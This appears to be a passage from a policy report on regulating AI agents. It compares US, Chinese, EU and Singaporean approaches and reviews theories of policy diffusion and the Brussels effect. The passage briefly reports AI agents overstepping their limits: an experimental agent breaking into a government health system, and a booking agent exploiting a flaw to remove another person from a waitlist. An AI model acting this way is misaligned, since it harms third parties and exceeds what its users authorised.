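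In its early months the initiative mostly gathered opinions. Companies had until 9 March to answer questions on agent security and until 2 April to comment on a paper about identity and authorisation. Meetings on barriers to adoption in particular sectors were due to start in April.

None of this creates a duty for the retailer, but a standard can still be hard to avoid. Suppose Agent A has to ask a courier company's agent about a missing parcel. The courier's agent needs to check that Agent A represents the retailer. If most couriers adopt the same method for this, the retailer will adopt it too, since otherwise its agent can't get an answer. A government can also make a voluntary text compulsory later. NIST published its Cybersecurity Framework in 2014 as voluntary guidance, and a 2017 presidential order required federal agencies to use it.

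Agent identity is also the area where American work overlaps most with Singapore's. IMDA's advice to give every agent its own identity works inside one company, but agents from different companies need a common technical method. A standard backed by American software firms is more likely to provide one than a framework document.

In May 2026, agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand published joint guidance on the security of agents. The guidance is advisory and carries no penalties. New Zealand has only about five million people, so a small state did help to issue guidance on agents jointly with a large regulatory bloc. But it took part as a long-standing security partner of the other four countries, a position that Singapore does not share.

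### China: a plan for agents

China's Implementation Opinions of May 2026 have 38 numbered points, well over half of them about developing and using agents. They list 19 areas of application, from factory scheduling and crop diseases to court documents. The policy serves a broader target, set in 2025, for more than 70% of potential users to have adopted new smart devices, agents and similar applications by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. *Agents Speed into Use as "Digital Employees" Enter Every Industry* (Zhou, Wang and Li, 2026) reports survey data showing that 40.3% of Chinese companies had adopted agents in the first half of 2026, up from 17.3% at the end of 2024.

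Point 6, on who decides, is the part closest to Singapore's framework. In Geopolitechs' translation, it separates decisions only the user may take, decisions that need the user's authorisation, and decisions the agent may take alone. Users keep the right to know what the agent decides alone and the final say over those decisions, and the agent must not exceed what they have authorised.

Point 6 gives no examples, but Zhou and colleagues describe a phone assistant that shows how it might work. The user says "I'm going home at six, book me a car", and the assistant works out the time and destination, opens a ride-hailing app and picks the car and the route. Under point 6, the assistant could reasonably choose the route by itself, and it could book the car because the user asked for one. Only the user might be allowed to decide whether to add a new payment card.

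A phone assistant has one obvious user, but Agent A does not, because the retailer deploys it, the customer talks to it, and they want different things when a refund is in dispute. Agent B is a harder case because the applicants, who most need to know about its decisions, are not its users. Point 6 seems to be written for personal assistants, and read literally, it would give a rejected candidate nothing. The AI Act handles this better because a firm that uses a high-risk system has duties towards the people it affects.

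The University of Hong Kong's *Chinese AI Agents Guidelines* (2026) contrasts China's top-down approach and chosen sectors with Singapore's bottom-up approach. This fairly describes how each government worked, but the two governments' texts are similar on permissions. Both call for limits on what an agent can do without asking, traceable records, and a person who can intervene.

### Whether the Opinions bind firms

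Accounts differ on whether the Opinions are guidance or law. Caixin Global's *China issues guidelines to standardize AI agent development* (2026) describes them as guidelines and as a policy framework. The Geopolitechs commentary says that firms in sensitive sectors "will face" filing requirements, testing and product recalls, which sounds like law.

The Chinese document sets no penalties and no date on which any duty begins. Nearly all its instructions are for officials, who are to study, explore, support, guide or encourage something. Where it mentions companies directly, it is usually still instructing officials. For example, the government is to "encourage" enterprises to develop products in line with the relevant standards, according to the bilingual text from Sinocism, a newsletter on China. Even the demand that agents stay within their authorisation appears in an instruction to the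 authorities to define the boundaries between the kinds of decision.

Point 11 of the Opinions contains the strongest wording. For sensitive sectors, the internet regulator and the relevant ministries are to decide which uses are permissible and to apply filing, testing and recalls, but "in accordance with laws, regulations", other regulatory requirements and safety standards. The power to order a recall therefore has to come from another rule. Point 5 calls for faster research into policies and regulations for agents, which suggests that the Opinions are not themselves that regulation. In the press briefing that accompanied the text, an official from the internet regulator described the section on permissions and behaviour as guidance for product development.

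The Opinions therefore impose no enforceable duty on firms by themselves. But they commit three powerful government bodies to a direction, and a Chinese company would be unwise to treat them like a foreign regulator's advice. Firms respond much more sharply to binding rules. On 10 April, five departments issued interim measures on AI services that imitate human personality and build emotional relationships, as Duan, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Regulatory Thread and Compliance Boundaries of Humanlike AI Interaction*. In the days before the measures took effect on 15 July, ByteDance and Alibaba moved to disable custom humanlike agents in their Doubao and Qwen apps, according to Chen (2026) in *Are we human?*. Although these products are called agents, the companies appear to have been responding to the measures rather than the Opinions.

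Several other Chinese instruments on agents have followed, with very different legal force.

| Instrument | Date in 2026 | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Interim measures on humanlike AI services | Effective 15 July | Binding |
| Implementation Opinions on agents | 8 May | Directs officials |
| National standards on connecting agents | June | Technical guidance |
| Notice on phones and other devices with built-in agents | 6 November | Works through device approval |
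| Industry pact on agents | November | Voluntary |

The November notice is probably the most important for firms. Manufacturers need the industry ministry's approval to sell phones in China, and the ministry is now adding agents to that process. Zhao (2026) reports in *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology: Strengthening Network-Access Management for Agent Devices* that devices that come with an agent will go through a risk assessment and more detailed testing. To upgrade the agent over the internet, a maker needs a plan that experts have assessed. The ministry also wants app developers to declare whether agents may operate their apps, a question that neither IMDA nor the Opinions settle. This declaration protects the owner of the service that the agent uses, as well as the agent's user.

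The industry pact came out at a conference in Wuzhen. Science and Technology Daily's *Agents' Secure Interconnection Gets a Self-Discipline Pact* (2026) reports 20 founding organisations, including Huawei, Tencent, Ant and Alibaba. The pact matches the Opinions' call for companies to write their own rules in lower-risk areas.

China is also competing over standards. Its national series covers how agents identify themselves, describe their abilities, find one another and call tools. According to Zhu (2026), in *The Agent Internet Moves from Concept to Reality*, the reasoning is that international protocols such as MCP and A2A have not won general agreement. Both come from American companies, Anthropic and Google. In July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, proposed open international standards for agents, with mutual recognition and help for developing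 countries. Its *Global Cooperation Initiative on Agent Trust, Interconnection and Interoperability* (2026) also warns against the "one-way export" of governance models. A government could adopt Chinese technical standards on those terms without adopting Chinese law.

Hong Kong provides one early case of mainland Chinese guidance on agents being used elsewhere. In August, its privacy regulator, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner for Personal Data (2026), published a safety checklist for organisations and individuals who use agents. In preparing it, the regulator referred to a guide that the mainland's cybersecurity standards committee had released a month before. Hong Kong is part of China, so this is weak evidence of how foreign governments will act. But it is a financial centre with a separate legal system and about 7.5 million people, and Singapore's framework was also available to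 its regulator.

### Is extending existing law enough?

The argument that the EU needs no rules written for agents holds only if the AI Act's definitions cover agents, its duties suit software that acts in many steps, and regulators can enforce those duties.

The Act's definitions are its strongest part. Its definition of an AI system has included autonomy and effects on the surroundings from the start, so it covers Agent A without being stretched. One awkward case is a general office assistant that its maker never meant for hiring. If a manager asks it to rank fifty applicants, the purpose that would make it high-risk appears only at that moment. Under the Act, a firm that turns an ordinary system to a high-risk use takes on the provider's duties. That is coherent as law, but most managers will not know that a typed request could have that effect.

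The other awkward case is an agent still in the laboratory. The definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release. The OpenAI agent that broke into an Australian government health system was experimental. If the model behind such an agent were unreleased, its maker could argue that the Act did not yet apply. The AI Office could reply that makers of the most capable models must also deal with systemic risks that arise during development, and it isn't clear who would win.

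How well the duties suit agents depends on the agent. They fit Agent B fairly well, because a rule written for hiring agents would also require logs, human oversight and data checks. Such a rule might specify more precisely which steps a person should check, since an agent may open files, discard applications and send messages long before anyone sees a result.

The Act subjects agents outside the high-risk list only to disclosure rules and, in extreme cases, bans. Its defenders would argue that Agent A doesn't need more. If the agent pays out too much, the retailer loses its own money, so it has good reason to set limits. If the agent wrongly refuses a refund, the customer has the same rights under consumer law as before, and data protection law covers leaks. This argument works for refunds because the harm falls either on the firm that controls the agent or on someone with a legal claim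 against that firm.

These laws work less well when the harm falls on a stranger. In an example from IMDA, an agent found a flaw in a gym's booking system and removed another person from the waiting list. Booking a class is not a high-risk use, and telling the user that the agent is an AI does not help the person who lost a place, who may never learn why. Laws against computer misuse usually depend on intent, and the user intended only to book a class. The duties on model makers cover loss of control, but they are aimed at large-scale harm. Thousands of small intrusions by different people's agents could add up to a serious problem without any one of them reaching that scale. IMDA advises limiting each agent's permissions, and making that an obligation would address the problem more directly.

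The claim about enforcement has the least evidence for or against it. Extending an existing law usually makes penalties available at once. In the EU, this is true for the disclosure rules, the bans and the rules for model makers, but the delay means penalties for high-risk uses won't be available until December 2027. Some breaches are also much easier to find than others. Customers can notice and complain when a chat window isn't labelled as AI, but nobody outside the retailer can see that Agent A has more access to the payment system than it needs, and the Act gives inspectors little reason to check.

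Until this year, China also relied on extending existing rules to agents. In October 2025, *Lexicon* (2025), from Stanford University's DigiChina project, found that concrete regulation of agents still came from existing rules on data, cybersecurity, recommendation algorithms and generative AI. Seven months later the government published a separate policy on agents. The official who presented it said the reason was that agents' high autonomy and wide permissions had brought security risks, such as leaks of private data, unauthorised actions and loss of control. This is some evidence, though not strong, that a government with plenty of AI rules can still find them insufficient for agents, because China also wanted to promote an industry and the policy added no enforceable duties.

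The European Commission says it will consider strategies for the risks of agents "if need be", and its AI Office has invited bids for technical help with AI safety, including a contract to evaluate whether agents are safe and secure.

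## Policy diffusion: how rules spread between governments

Policy diffusion occurs when one government's choice of a policy changes the chance that another adopts it. Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2006), in *The International Diffusion of Liberalism*, describe it as decisions "systematically conditioned by prior policy choices made in other countries". Identical rules in two countries are not diffusion if neither government influenced the other.

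For example, IMDA advises giving every AI agent its own identity. A regulator elsewhere could give the same advice in 2027 because it had read Singapore's, or because a competent security engineer had independently suggested the same fix for the same problem with login systems.

Gilardi's *Transnational diffusion* (2012) traces this problem to 1889, when the British statistician Francis Galton commented on a paper comparing marriage laws in different societies. Galton wanted to know how far the customs were independent, since some tribes might have taken them from a common source.

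Gilardi also distinguishes diffusion from convergence, which is growing similarity between countries' policies. Convergence is one possible result of the diffusion process, but governments can converge without any contact by reacting to the same event. Policies can also remain different after diffusion, for example if a regulator studies the Singapore framework and adopts only the part about informing customers.

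Even in a well-documented case, it can be hard to tell whether governments imitated one another or responded separately to the same problem. By 2 April 2020, 38 American states had followed the first few in ordering residents to stay at home. Shipan and Volden, in *Why Bad Policies Spread (and Good Ones Don't)*, describe the later states as imitators. Some probably were, since Virginia, Maryland and the District of Columbia acted within hours of one another. But every state faced the same virus, and many would have acted without an example to follow.

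### Four mechanisms

Simmons and colleagues identify four ways in which one government's policy can affect another's: learning, competition, emulation and coercion.

Learning means that results elsewhere change officials' beliefs about what a policy will do. Italy banned smoking in bars and restaurants, and the ban went far more smoothly than people expected. Ticino, the Italian-speaking Swiss canton on the border, then passed its own ban, according to Gilardi. Other cantons followed, and the federal government eventually set national minimum rules. Italy's reputation for weak enforcement made its example more persuasive, because the Swiss could assume that a rule that worked in Italy would work at home.

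Governments can also learn the wrong lesson. Chile privatised its pensions in 1981, and several Latin American countries copied the reform after seeing Chilean savings rise. The rise later turned out to have mostly other causes.

Competition means that a government adopts a policy because its rivals for trade or investment have it. Bilateral investment treaties, which give foreign investors legal protection, spread largely in this way. A country that mainly sells coffee to Europe becomes more likely to sign one if other coffee exporters to Europe have signed, but not if the signatories sell steel to North America. The treaties can spread this way even if they don't attract investors, as long as governments believe they do. Competition can also raise standards when firms adjust to the rules of a large market they want to sell in.

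Emulation means copying a policy because of which other governments have it, or because it seems to be what a respectable state does. Between 1950 and 1970, countries of every political system and level of wealth expanded mass schooling, which had come to be seen as the route to growth and democracy. Karch (2024), in *Policy Diffusion among the U.S. States*, adds that officials may copy a state they see as similar to their own whether or not the policy succeeded there.

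Coercion means that a powerful government or organisation changes the consequences of refusing. The EU required candidate countries in Central and Eastern Europe to adopt its legislation and reform their institutions before they could join. Gilardi reports an estimate that the prospect of membership explained about 40% of the variation in regulatory quality among countries moving away from communism. The method worked less well after 2004, because governments in countries such as Serbia and Turkey had too much to lose politically by complying, especially on minority rights. Gilardi doubts that coercion counts as diffusion, since it works from the top down, but includes it because most researchers do.

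Singapore cannot coerce other governments into adopting its approach to AI agents. Competition might help the approach spread, but governments competing for AI firms would mostly want to match its lack of penalties, which they could do without adopting IMDA's advice on permissions. Learning requires evidence of results, which IMDA's case studies mostly lack. That leaves emulation, which depends on Singapore's reputation as a competent regulator.

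Some researchers think this account of diffusion has too little politics in it. In *The politics of policy diffusion*, Gilardi and Wasserfallen (2019) argue that in the dominant model, decision makers simply evaluate what a policy did elsewhere. Politicians also care about elections. Gilardi found that when wealthy countries considered cutting unemployment benefits, right-wing governments responded more to evidence of how cuts had affected elections abroad, while left-wing governments responded more to evidence of the cuts' policy effects.

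Gilardi and Wasserfallen also want researchers to look beyond the moment of adoption. Gilardi, Shipan and Wüest (2019), in *Policy Diffusion*, used text analysis to study how Americans described smoking restrictions. Some of the ways the issue was framed in a state depended on how common the restrictions already were in the states it was linked to. A foreign rule can therefore change a country's debate before the country adopts a similar rule, and perhaps even if it never does.

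### Testing for diffusion

Researchers usually start by assuming that governments decide independently, and then look for evidence against it. The most common tool is an event-history model, which estimates the chance that a government without a policy will adopt it in a given year:

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(βX + ρ × weighted number of prior adopters)

Here h(t) is the chance of adoption in year t, and h₀(t) is the baseline chance in that year. X stands for the country's own characteristics, such as its wealth or the party in power, and β measures their effects. The last term counts the other governments that already have the policy, giving more weight to those with closer links to the country. ρ (rho) is the effect of each linked adopter. If ρ is zero, other governments' choices don't affect the country's chance of adoption.

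Suppose, using invented numbers, that a country's own characteristics give it a 5% chance of adopting rules on AI agents in a given year. Two countries with full links to it have already adopted such rules, and ρ is 0.4. Its chance becomes 5% × exp(0.4 × 2), or about 11%. If nothing else changed for five years, its chance of adopting in that period would be 45% instead of 23%. If one of the two links had half the weight, the yearly chance would be about 9%.

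Researchers choose the weights to match the mechanism they suspect. For competition, they give more weight to countries that export the same goods to the same places, and for emulation, they might favor countries that share a language or religion.

The model can mislead if it leaves out an event that affects every country. Suppose that, after two linked countries had adopted rules, an AI agent caused a widely reported disaster that doubled every country's yearly chance of adoption. A researcher who ignored the disaster would estimate ρ at about 0.35, even if no government had paid attention to another's rules.

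Shipan and Volden (2008), in *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, tested all four mechanisms on three types of smoking law in the 675 largest American cities between 1975 and 2000: restrictions in government buildings, restrictions in restaurants, and limits on young people's access to tobacco. For each type of law, the data include each city once a year until it passed one. In their version of the model, each mechanism multiplies the odds of adoption (the chance that a city adopts divided by the chance that it does not). The table, calculated from the published coefficients, gives the effect of each mechanism alone and then in a model that includes all four.

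| Mechanism | What Shipan and Volden measured | Effect on odds, alone | Effect on odds, all four together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | 10 percentage points more of the state's population already under a local law | +49% | +38% |
| Competition | A typical (one standard deviation) rise in the population of nearby cities without the law, relative to the city's own | −33% | −26% |
| Emulation | The nearest bigger city has the law | About three times as high | +58% |
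| Coercion | The state has its own law | −26% | −29% |
| Coercion | The state forbids local laws | −94% | −94% |

The effect of a bigger neighbour shrinks sharply in the last column because much of the apparent emulation was learning from cities across the state. The remaining effect also faded quickly. When Shipan and Volden used conditions from two years earlier, the coefficient for emulation fell by nearly half, while those for learning and competition fell by less than a quarter.

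Shipan and Volden's measure of learning is weaker than it looks. They had no data on how well each city's law worked, so they measured how much opportunity a city had to learn. They defend this by arguing that cities rarely repealed smoking laws and that health research generally found the laws effective. But a city might also join a large group of adopters to avoid looking backward. Gilardi points out that different researchers have used the number of earlier adopters as a sign of learning, of competition and of emulation. There is strong evidence that policies diffuse, but much weaker evidence about why.

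Country-pair models come closer to explaining why policies spread. Each observation pairs a possible borrower with a possible source, and the researcher tests whether the borrower's policy moved closer to the source's. Craig Volden applied the method to American states' health insurance programmes for children. He found that states tended to copy programmes in states where the proportion of poor children without insurance had fallen, which suggests learning. The method would suit rules for AI agents because it could show whether a country's rules were moving towards Singapore's or China's.

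A third method compares texts. Software breaks two documents into short runs of words and counts how many they share. The researcher then discards standard legal phrases and checks which document came first. Some copying is obvious without software. When Venezuela copied Mexico's blacklist of tax havens, it left its own name on the list, and its law still referred to the wishes of the Mexican legislature and the need to respect the Mexican constitution.

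Comparing texts will miss an idea that officials have reworded, and it can exaggerate influence where everyone uses the same vocabulary. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (2026) gives shared vocabulary as one reason why governments' public lists of their AI systems may look alike. They may also look alike because officials face similar administrative problems, or because the same general principles circulate everywhere.

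### How deep an adoption goes

All these methods depend on what counts as adopting a policy. A borrowed rule can reach five levels of depth. The examples are hypothetical.

| Level | What the borrowing government does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cited | Names the foreign rule in a speech, report or consultation | A minister praises the Singapore framework |
| Copied | Reuses the text or structure with little change | A guide repeats IMDA's four parts |
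| Adapted | Rewrites the rule to suit local law and firms | A regulator sets its own thresholds for human approval |
| Made binding | Puts the rule into law or licence conditions | Banks must have a person approve large payments by agents |
| Enforced | Inspects firms and penalises breaches | The regulator fines a bank that let its agent exceed the limit |

Governments don't always go through the levels in order. Venezuela went straight from copying to binding law.

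Suppose 20 governments cite the Singapore framework, nine of them copy or adapt it, three make some of it binding and one enforces it. A researcher who counts citations as adoptions would report 20, although firms face a penalty in only one country. A government that promotes its framework abroad also has an incentive to collect citations.

Reaching the fourth level does not guarantee the fifth. Many countries ratified welfare rights treaties from the International Labour Organization, a UN agency, but ratification led to higher welfare spending only in developed countries. Simmons and colleagues are reluctant to call this bad faith, since poorer governments may have accepted the norm but lacked the money to act on it. Gilardi cites a study that found a similar gap in labour rights. Countries that traded heavily with partners where workers had strong rights tended to strengthen their own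 workers' rights, but the effect was larger for laws than for workplace practice.

How a policy spreads also depends on its type. The political scientist Kurt Weyland distinguishes a model, which is a specific design such as Chile's private pensions, from a principle, such as universal health coverage. Governments are more likely to adopt a model without major changes, while they interpret principles in different ways. Much of the Singapore framework is closer to a principle, so two countries could both follow its advice on human approval and end up with very different rules.

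### Whom governments copy

Neighbouring countries influence one another, but less than a map of adoptions might suggest. Countries tend to be about as democratic as their neighbours, for example, but one study found that neighbours' influence is small. Other links often matter more. Beth Simmons and Zachary Elkins studied financial liberalisation in 182 countries and found that governments followed countries that competed with them for capital, had the same main religion, or had fast economic growth.

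The factors that drive diffusion vary by policy. Simmons and colleagues report that competition affected which countries signed investment treaties, but that shared region, language and colonial history had no detectable effect. After the United States reformed its corporate taxes in 1986, countries with similar market economies followed most closely.

A country's size affects both how it copies and whether others copy it. In Shipan and Volden's data, the nearest bigger city's law raised the odds of adoption by about 56% for a city of 100,000 people, but by only about 10% for a city of a million. Smaller cities were also worse at learning and more exposed to competition. Shipan and Volden attribute these differences to bigger cities' larger and more professional governments. If they are right, Singapore may behave more like a big city than its population suggests, because it has a large and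 expert civil service. Small states with few officials are more likely to copy.

Chile shows that a country doesn't have to be large for others to copy its policies. It had about 11 million people when it privatised its pensions, slightly too many to count as a small state in this report. It offered a bold, specific reform and figures that seemed to show success.

### The case for large states

Katerina Linos, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, gives a reason why most small states will have less influence on other governments' policies. In *The Democratic Foundations of Policy Diffusion* (2013), she argues that voters know little about policy design and worry that a proposed reform may be extreme or badly thought out. Politicians can reassure them by pointing out that a large, rich and familiar country already has it, so they tend to cite such countries even when a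 smaller or more distant one would be a better model. In survey experiments, Americans supported social policies more after learning that other Western countries had them or that the United Nations recommended them.

Singapore's framework probably has less influence on other governments at the later levels of adoption, when they pass laws, than at the earlier ones, when they issue guidance. Voters pay little attention to guidance on an agent's permissions, so officials can borrow it from whoever wrote it best. A law with penalties has to get through parliament, where a minister may find it more useful to cite Brussels or Washington than Singapore.

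In *All Politics Is Global* (2007), the political scientist Daniel Drezner argues that the governments with the largest internal markets decide how the world regulates. Other countries' firms need access to those markets, so their governments face strong pressure to adjust. The large-market governments change their own rules only when the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. If they agree with each other, effective global standards follow, even if smaller countries object. If they disagree, rival standards appear, as happened when the United States and the EU regulated genetically modified crops differently and each sought allies.

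Drezner had the United States and the EU in mind, but China now counts as a third bloc. The three disagree about how to govern AI agents, so his theory predicts rival standards, with small states choosing among them. A small state could still write a good text, but the theory implies that the text will spread only as far as a bloc finds it useful.

### Small states as promoters of norms

Other researchers have studied cases in which small states changed what larger ones regard as acceptable. They build on an account by Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink, which Gilardi summarises. Campaigners called norm entrepreneurs first persuade some governments to accept a new standard. Once about a third of possible adopters (roughly 64 members of the United Nations) have accepted it, the rest come under pressure to conform, and eventually people stop arguing about the standard.

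Christine Ingebritsen applied this idea to the Scandinavian countries in *Norm Entrepreneurs* (2002), arguing that they had influenced world politics on the environment, security and aid despite their limited power. Annika Björkdahl studied how Sweden, which then had fewer than nine million people, persuaded the EU to work on preventing violent conflict. Sweden made this a priority when it held the rotating presidency of the Council of the EU in 2001, and EU leaders endorsed a programme on it that June.

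Norway led the negotiations that produced the 2008 treaty banning cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. More than 100 countries have joined, but the United States, Russia and China have not.

The law of the sea shows that a very small state can supply an idea that enters a treaty, while large states keep a good deal of control over what it means in practice. In 1967 Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, Arvid Pardo, proposed treating the deep seabed as the common heritage of mankind. The phrase entered the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which was negotiated at a conference whose last president was a Singaporean, Tommy Koh. But the United States and other industrial countries objected to the rules on seabed mining, and governments rewrote much of that part in 1994 to satisfy them. The United States has still not ratified the convention.

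There are two reasons to be cautious about applying this work to AI agents. Researchers mostly study successful campaigns, and nobody has a reliable count of the small-state proposals that failed. The best-known successes also concern matters such as weapons and war, where a government can feel shame about refusing. It is harder to shame a government for not adopting a technical rule, such as requiring a separate login for each software agent.

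Small states have an advantage in getting attention early, as the record of national AI strategies partly shows. *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (Faveri and Bhasin, 2026) reports a search for strategies in 205 countries and territories. Canada published the first in 2017, and Finland, which has about five and a half million people, and China followed that year. By the end of 2022, 68 countries had one, a third of those searched. The count then grew by about nine a year to reach 95 at the end of 2025, almost the same pace as in 2021 and 2022.

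### Do AI policies diffuse?

Faveri and Bhasin excluded strategies that were not public or not in English, leaving 74 national and three regional ones. They read each one and recorded which goals, methods and principles it contained, then compared the totals by year of publication.

| Element | National strategies that include it (of 74) |
|---|---|
| Support for national AI research | 71 |
| Ethical use of AI | 68 |
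| Building national capacity | 61 |
| Becoming a leader in AI | 59 |
| Human rights as a goal | 23 |
| National security as a goal | 15 |

Fewer than 30 of the strategies emphasised legislation and regulation, and fewer than 30 encouraged public consultation. Faveri and Bhasin call this "divergence within convergence", because governments agree on broad aims but differ on how to pursue them. African countries' strategies were the closest to their regional strategy, with only two of their national goals missing from the African Union's version. EU members matched the European Commission on regulation and economic aims but gave less weight to diversity and inclusion.

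These figures measure convergence but can't show who influenced whom, because a government that copied Canada would get the same mark as one that independently decided to fund AI research. Leaving out strategies in other languages may also hide groups of countries that copy one another, for example in Latin America. And a strategy that endorses ethical AI commits a government to very little, so even if the phrase spread between countries, the adoption would be shallow.

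To test whether Singapore's rules for agents are spreading, researchers would need a group of countries with close links to Singapore, a similar group without those links, and enough adoptions in both to compare. The framework is less than a year old, and too few governments have issued rules written for agents for researchers to make that comparison.

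## The Brussels effect: how a large market exports its rules

Rules can also spread to other countries without their governments adopting them. If a company has to redesign a product to sell it in Europe, it may find it cheaper to sell the redesigned product everywhere. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named this process in *The Brussels Effect* (2012). The EU needs no treaty for this because it sets conditions only for its own market, and companies apply them elsewhere out of self-interest.

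Bradford's *Exporting Standards* (2014) extends the older idea of the California effect. California's strict consumer and environmental rules spread to other American states because manufacturers wanted to sell in California and preferred to make one product. Bradford's theory conflicts with Drezner's, which predicts rival standards whenever the largest markets disagree. Bradford argues that under certain conditions the stricter of two large regulators prevails, since a product that meets the stricter rules usually meets the looser ones too.

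### The five conditions

The market has to be large relative to a firm's other sales. An EU directive on recyclable parts and toxic metals in cars had almost no effect on American carmakers, which sold virtually no cars in Europe, but Korean and Japanese carmakers, which sold many there, adapted to it.

The government also needs regulatory capacity, meaning the expertise to write good rules and the power to punish firms that break them, above all by shutting them out of the market. And it has to want strict rules. The United States led on consumer and environmental protection until the 1980s. European rules then became stricter, and American firms began adjusting to them. A government can't export lenient rules this way, because a firm that meets only those rules loses access to stricter markets.

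The target of the rule must be unable to leave easily. Consumers rarely move abroad to escape a product rule, but investors do move their money. If the EU taxed financial transactions heavily, traders could move their business to another financial centre.

Finally, firms must find it hard to split their product or conduct by market, which Bradford calls non-divisibility. The obstacle can be legal. In 2001 the EU blocked General Electric's $42 billion purchase of Honeywell, which the American authorities had cleared with conditions. This ended the deal everywhere, because two companies can't merge in one country and stay separate in another. The obstacle can also be technical, as when Google struggled to isolate the data it collected in Europe, or a matter of cost, as when Dow Chemical brought its whole production into line with EU chemical rules. Some products and practices are easy to split.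 Film distributors gave DVDs regional codes, and a multinational can offer longer holidays in France than in Texas.

In an interview, *The European Union in a globalised world* (2021), Bradford said that all five conditions must be met and that only the EU met them. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, add that the industry must be international. EU chemical rules spread because large chemical firms sell worldwide, but most metal producers sell within their own region, so EU rules on metals did not spread.

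### De facto and de jure effect

The Brussels effect is de facto when firms follow a foreign rule worldwide and de jure when other governments write it into their own law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the standard example of both.

The de facto evidence is fairly strong. Siegmann and Anderljung cite a study which found that 58% of popular websites gave American users the GDPR's rights to have their data deleted and to take it elsewhere. Most American companies in a PwC survey expected to spend between $1 million and $10 million on compliance. On the de jure side, countries including Japan, Argentina and New Zealand adopted similar rules within a few years.

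Bradford links the two effects by arguing that exporters who have paid to meet the strict rule then lobby their own government to impose it on competitors who sell only at home. This is plausible, but Siegmann and Anderljung found that researchers had demonstrated the sequence for only one piece of EU regulation, an environmental management scheme. Governments that copy the EU usually seem to have other reasons.

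One reason countries adopted EU-style data protection rules was that the European Commission can declare a country's data law adequate, which lets personal data flow there freely from the EU. To obtain this, Japan had to accept supplementary rules, according to *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South*, a report by ITIF, an American think tank critical of EU technology regulation. Those rules protect data received from the EU, so even in this successful case Japan's standard was partly split between EU data and other data.

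The EU may not deserve all the credit for the spread of data protection law. Some researchers trace it to a 1981 convention of the Council of Europe, a separate human rights organisation, which influenced the EU's own first data protection law. For AI, it matters more that the EU's AI Act has nothing like the GDPR's adequacy decisions, so a government that copies the Act gains no easier access to the EU market for its firms. Anyone who expects the Act to spread as the GDPR did has to explain what would replace that incentive.

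### A firm's two tests

In this theory, each firm makes two decisions. It should stay in the strict market if its profit there exceeds the cost of complying, and it should sell one version worldwide if running two costs more than applying the strict rule everywhere.

Suppose a supplier sells $1 billion of customer service agents a year, spread across countries in proportion to their GDP. The EU then accounts for about $180 million and Singapore for about $5 million. At a 20% profit margin, the supplier earns $36 million a year in the EU and $1 million in Singapore. These figures, like those below, are invented.

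A government now requires human approval of risky actions and logs that nobody can alter. The supplier pays $6 million a year to develop and test these features, plus 1% of sales wherever it applies the rule. It could also keep a second version without them for other countries, at an extra $10 million a year. The costs of the two options are:

One version = fixed cost + 1% of worldwide sales

Two versions = fixed cost + 1% of sales in the strict market + cost of the second version

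The table shows results for that rule, the same rule when a second version costs only $3 million, and a much cheaper rule requiring each agent to have its own identity. The identity rule costs $0.4 million a year to develop and 0.02% of sales to apply, and a second version costs $1 million.

| Rule | Market that imposes it | Profit there | Cost, one version | Cost, two versions | Supplier's choice |
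|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval and logs | EU-sized | $36m | $16m | $17.8m | Stay, one version worldwide |
| Approval and logs | Singapore-sized | $1m | $16m | $16.1m | Leave |
| Same, second version cheap | EU-sized | $36m | $16m | $10.8m | Stay, two versions |
| Same, second version cheap | Singapore-sized | $1m | $16m | $9.1m | Leave |
| Agent identity | EU-sized | $36m | $0.6m | $1.4m | Stay, one version worldwide |
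| Agent identity | Singapore-sized | $1m | $0.6m | $1.4m | Stay, one version worldwide |

Applying a rule worldwide costs a supplier the same whichever government wrote it, but the profit the supplier protects by doing so depends on the size of that government's market. A small market can therefore export only rules that cost less in total than the profit firms make there. A large market can export expensive rules, but only while making a separate version for that market would cost firms even more.

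The figures leave out customers' reactions, which Siegmann and Anderljung include. Buyers outside the EU may see compliance with EU rules as a sign of quality and pay more for it, or they may dislike it. If approval steps made the agent slower and this cut the supplier's sales outside the EU by 2%, the supplier would lose about $3.3 million in profit. Selling two versions would then be cheaper than selling one, so the supplier would apply the EU's rule only in the EU.

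### The forecast for the AI Act

Siegmann and Anderljung published their forecast in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT's release, and based it on the European Commission's draft of the Act. They estimated the EU's share of the world AI market at 15% or more and expected both kinds of effect from parts of the Act. The table compares their forecast of firms' behaviour with what had happened by late 2026.

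| Part of the Act | Forecast of de facto effect | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| AI in medical devices, toys and machinery | Likely | No test yet |
| Hiring and managing workers | Plausible | No test yet |
| General-purpose models | Likely for some | Enforceable since August 2026, so there is little evidence |
| Telling people that they are dealing with an AI | Weak | In force since August 2026, with a few early signs |
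| Credit, education and government uses | Unlikely | No test yet |

The delay to the high-risk duties has removed the best chance to check the forecast, and the early evidence is more about what companies write than what they do. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) examined the descriptions that developers post with their work on Hugging Face, the largest platform for sharing AI models. By 3 September, 1,394 of them mentioned the Act. Of these, 1,128 did so mainly in short statements about who was responsible for compliance, without explaining how anyone had complied. Some developers may comply without naming the Act, so the count could miss real changes.

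An opinion article in the Brussels Times, *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, is more hopeful. It cites a Thomson Reuters Foundation analysis of almost 3,000 companies, in which nearly half of those that mention the Act in their disclosures are headquartered outside the EU. But a company with European customers has to mention the Act whether or not it changes its practices outside Europe. The article also says that some American firms responded to earlier EU laws by redesigning only their European services.

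Companies have barely begun to implement the Act. In a survey reported in *From Obligation to Specification* (2026), 40% of companies were experimenting with its requirements or adapting their processes, and only one organisation had fully implemented them.

### Two other readings of the Act

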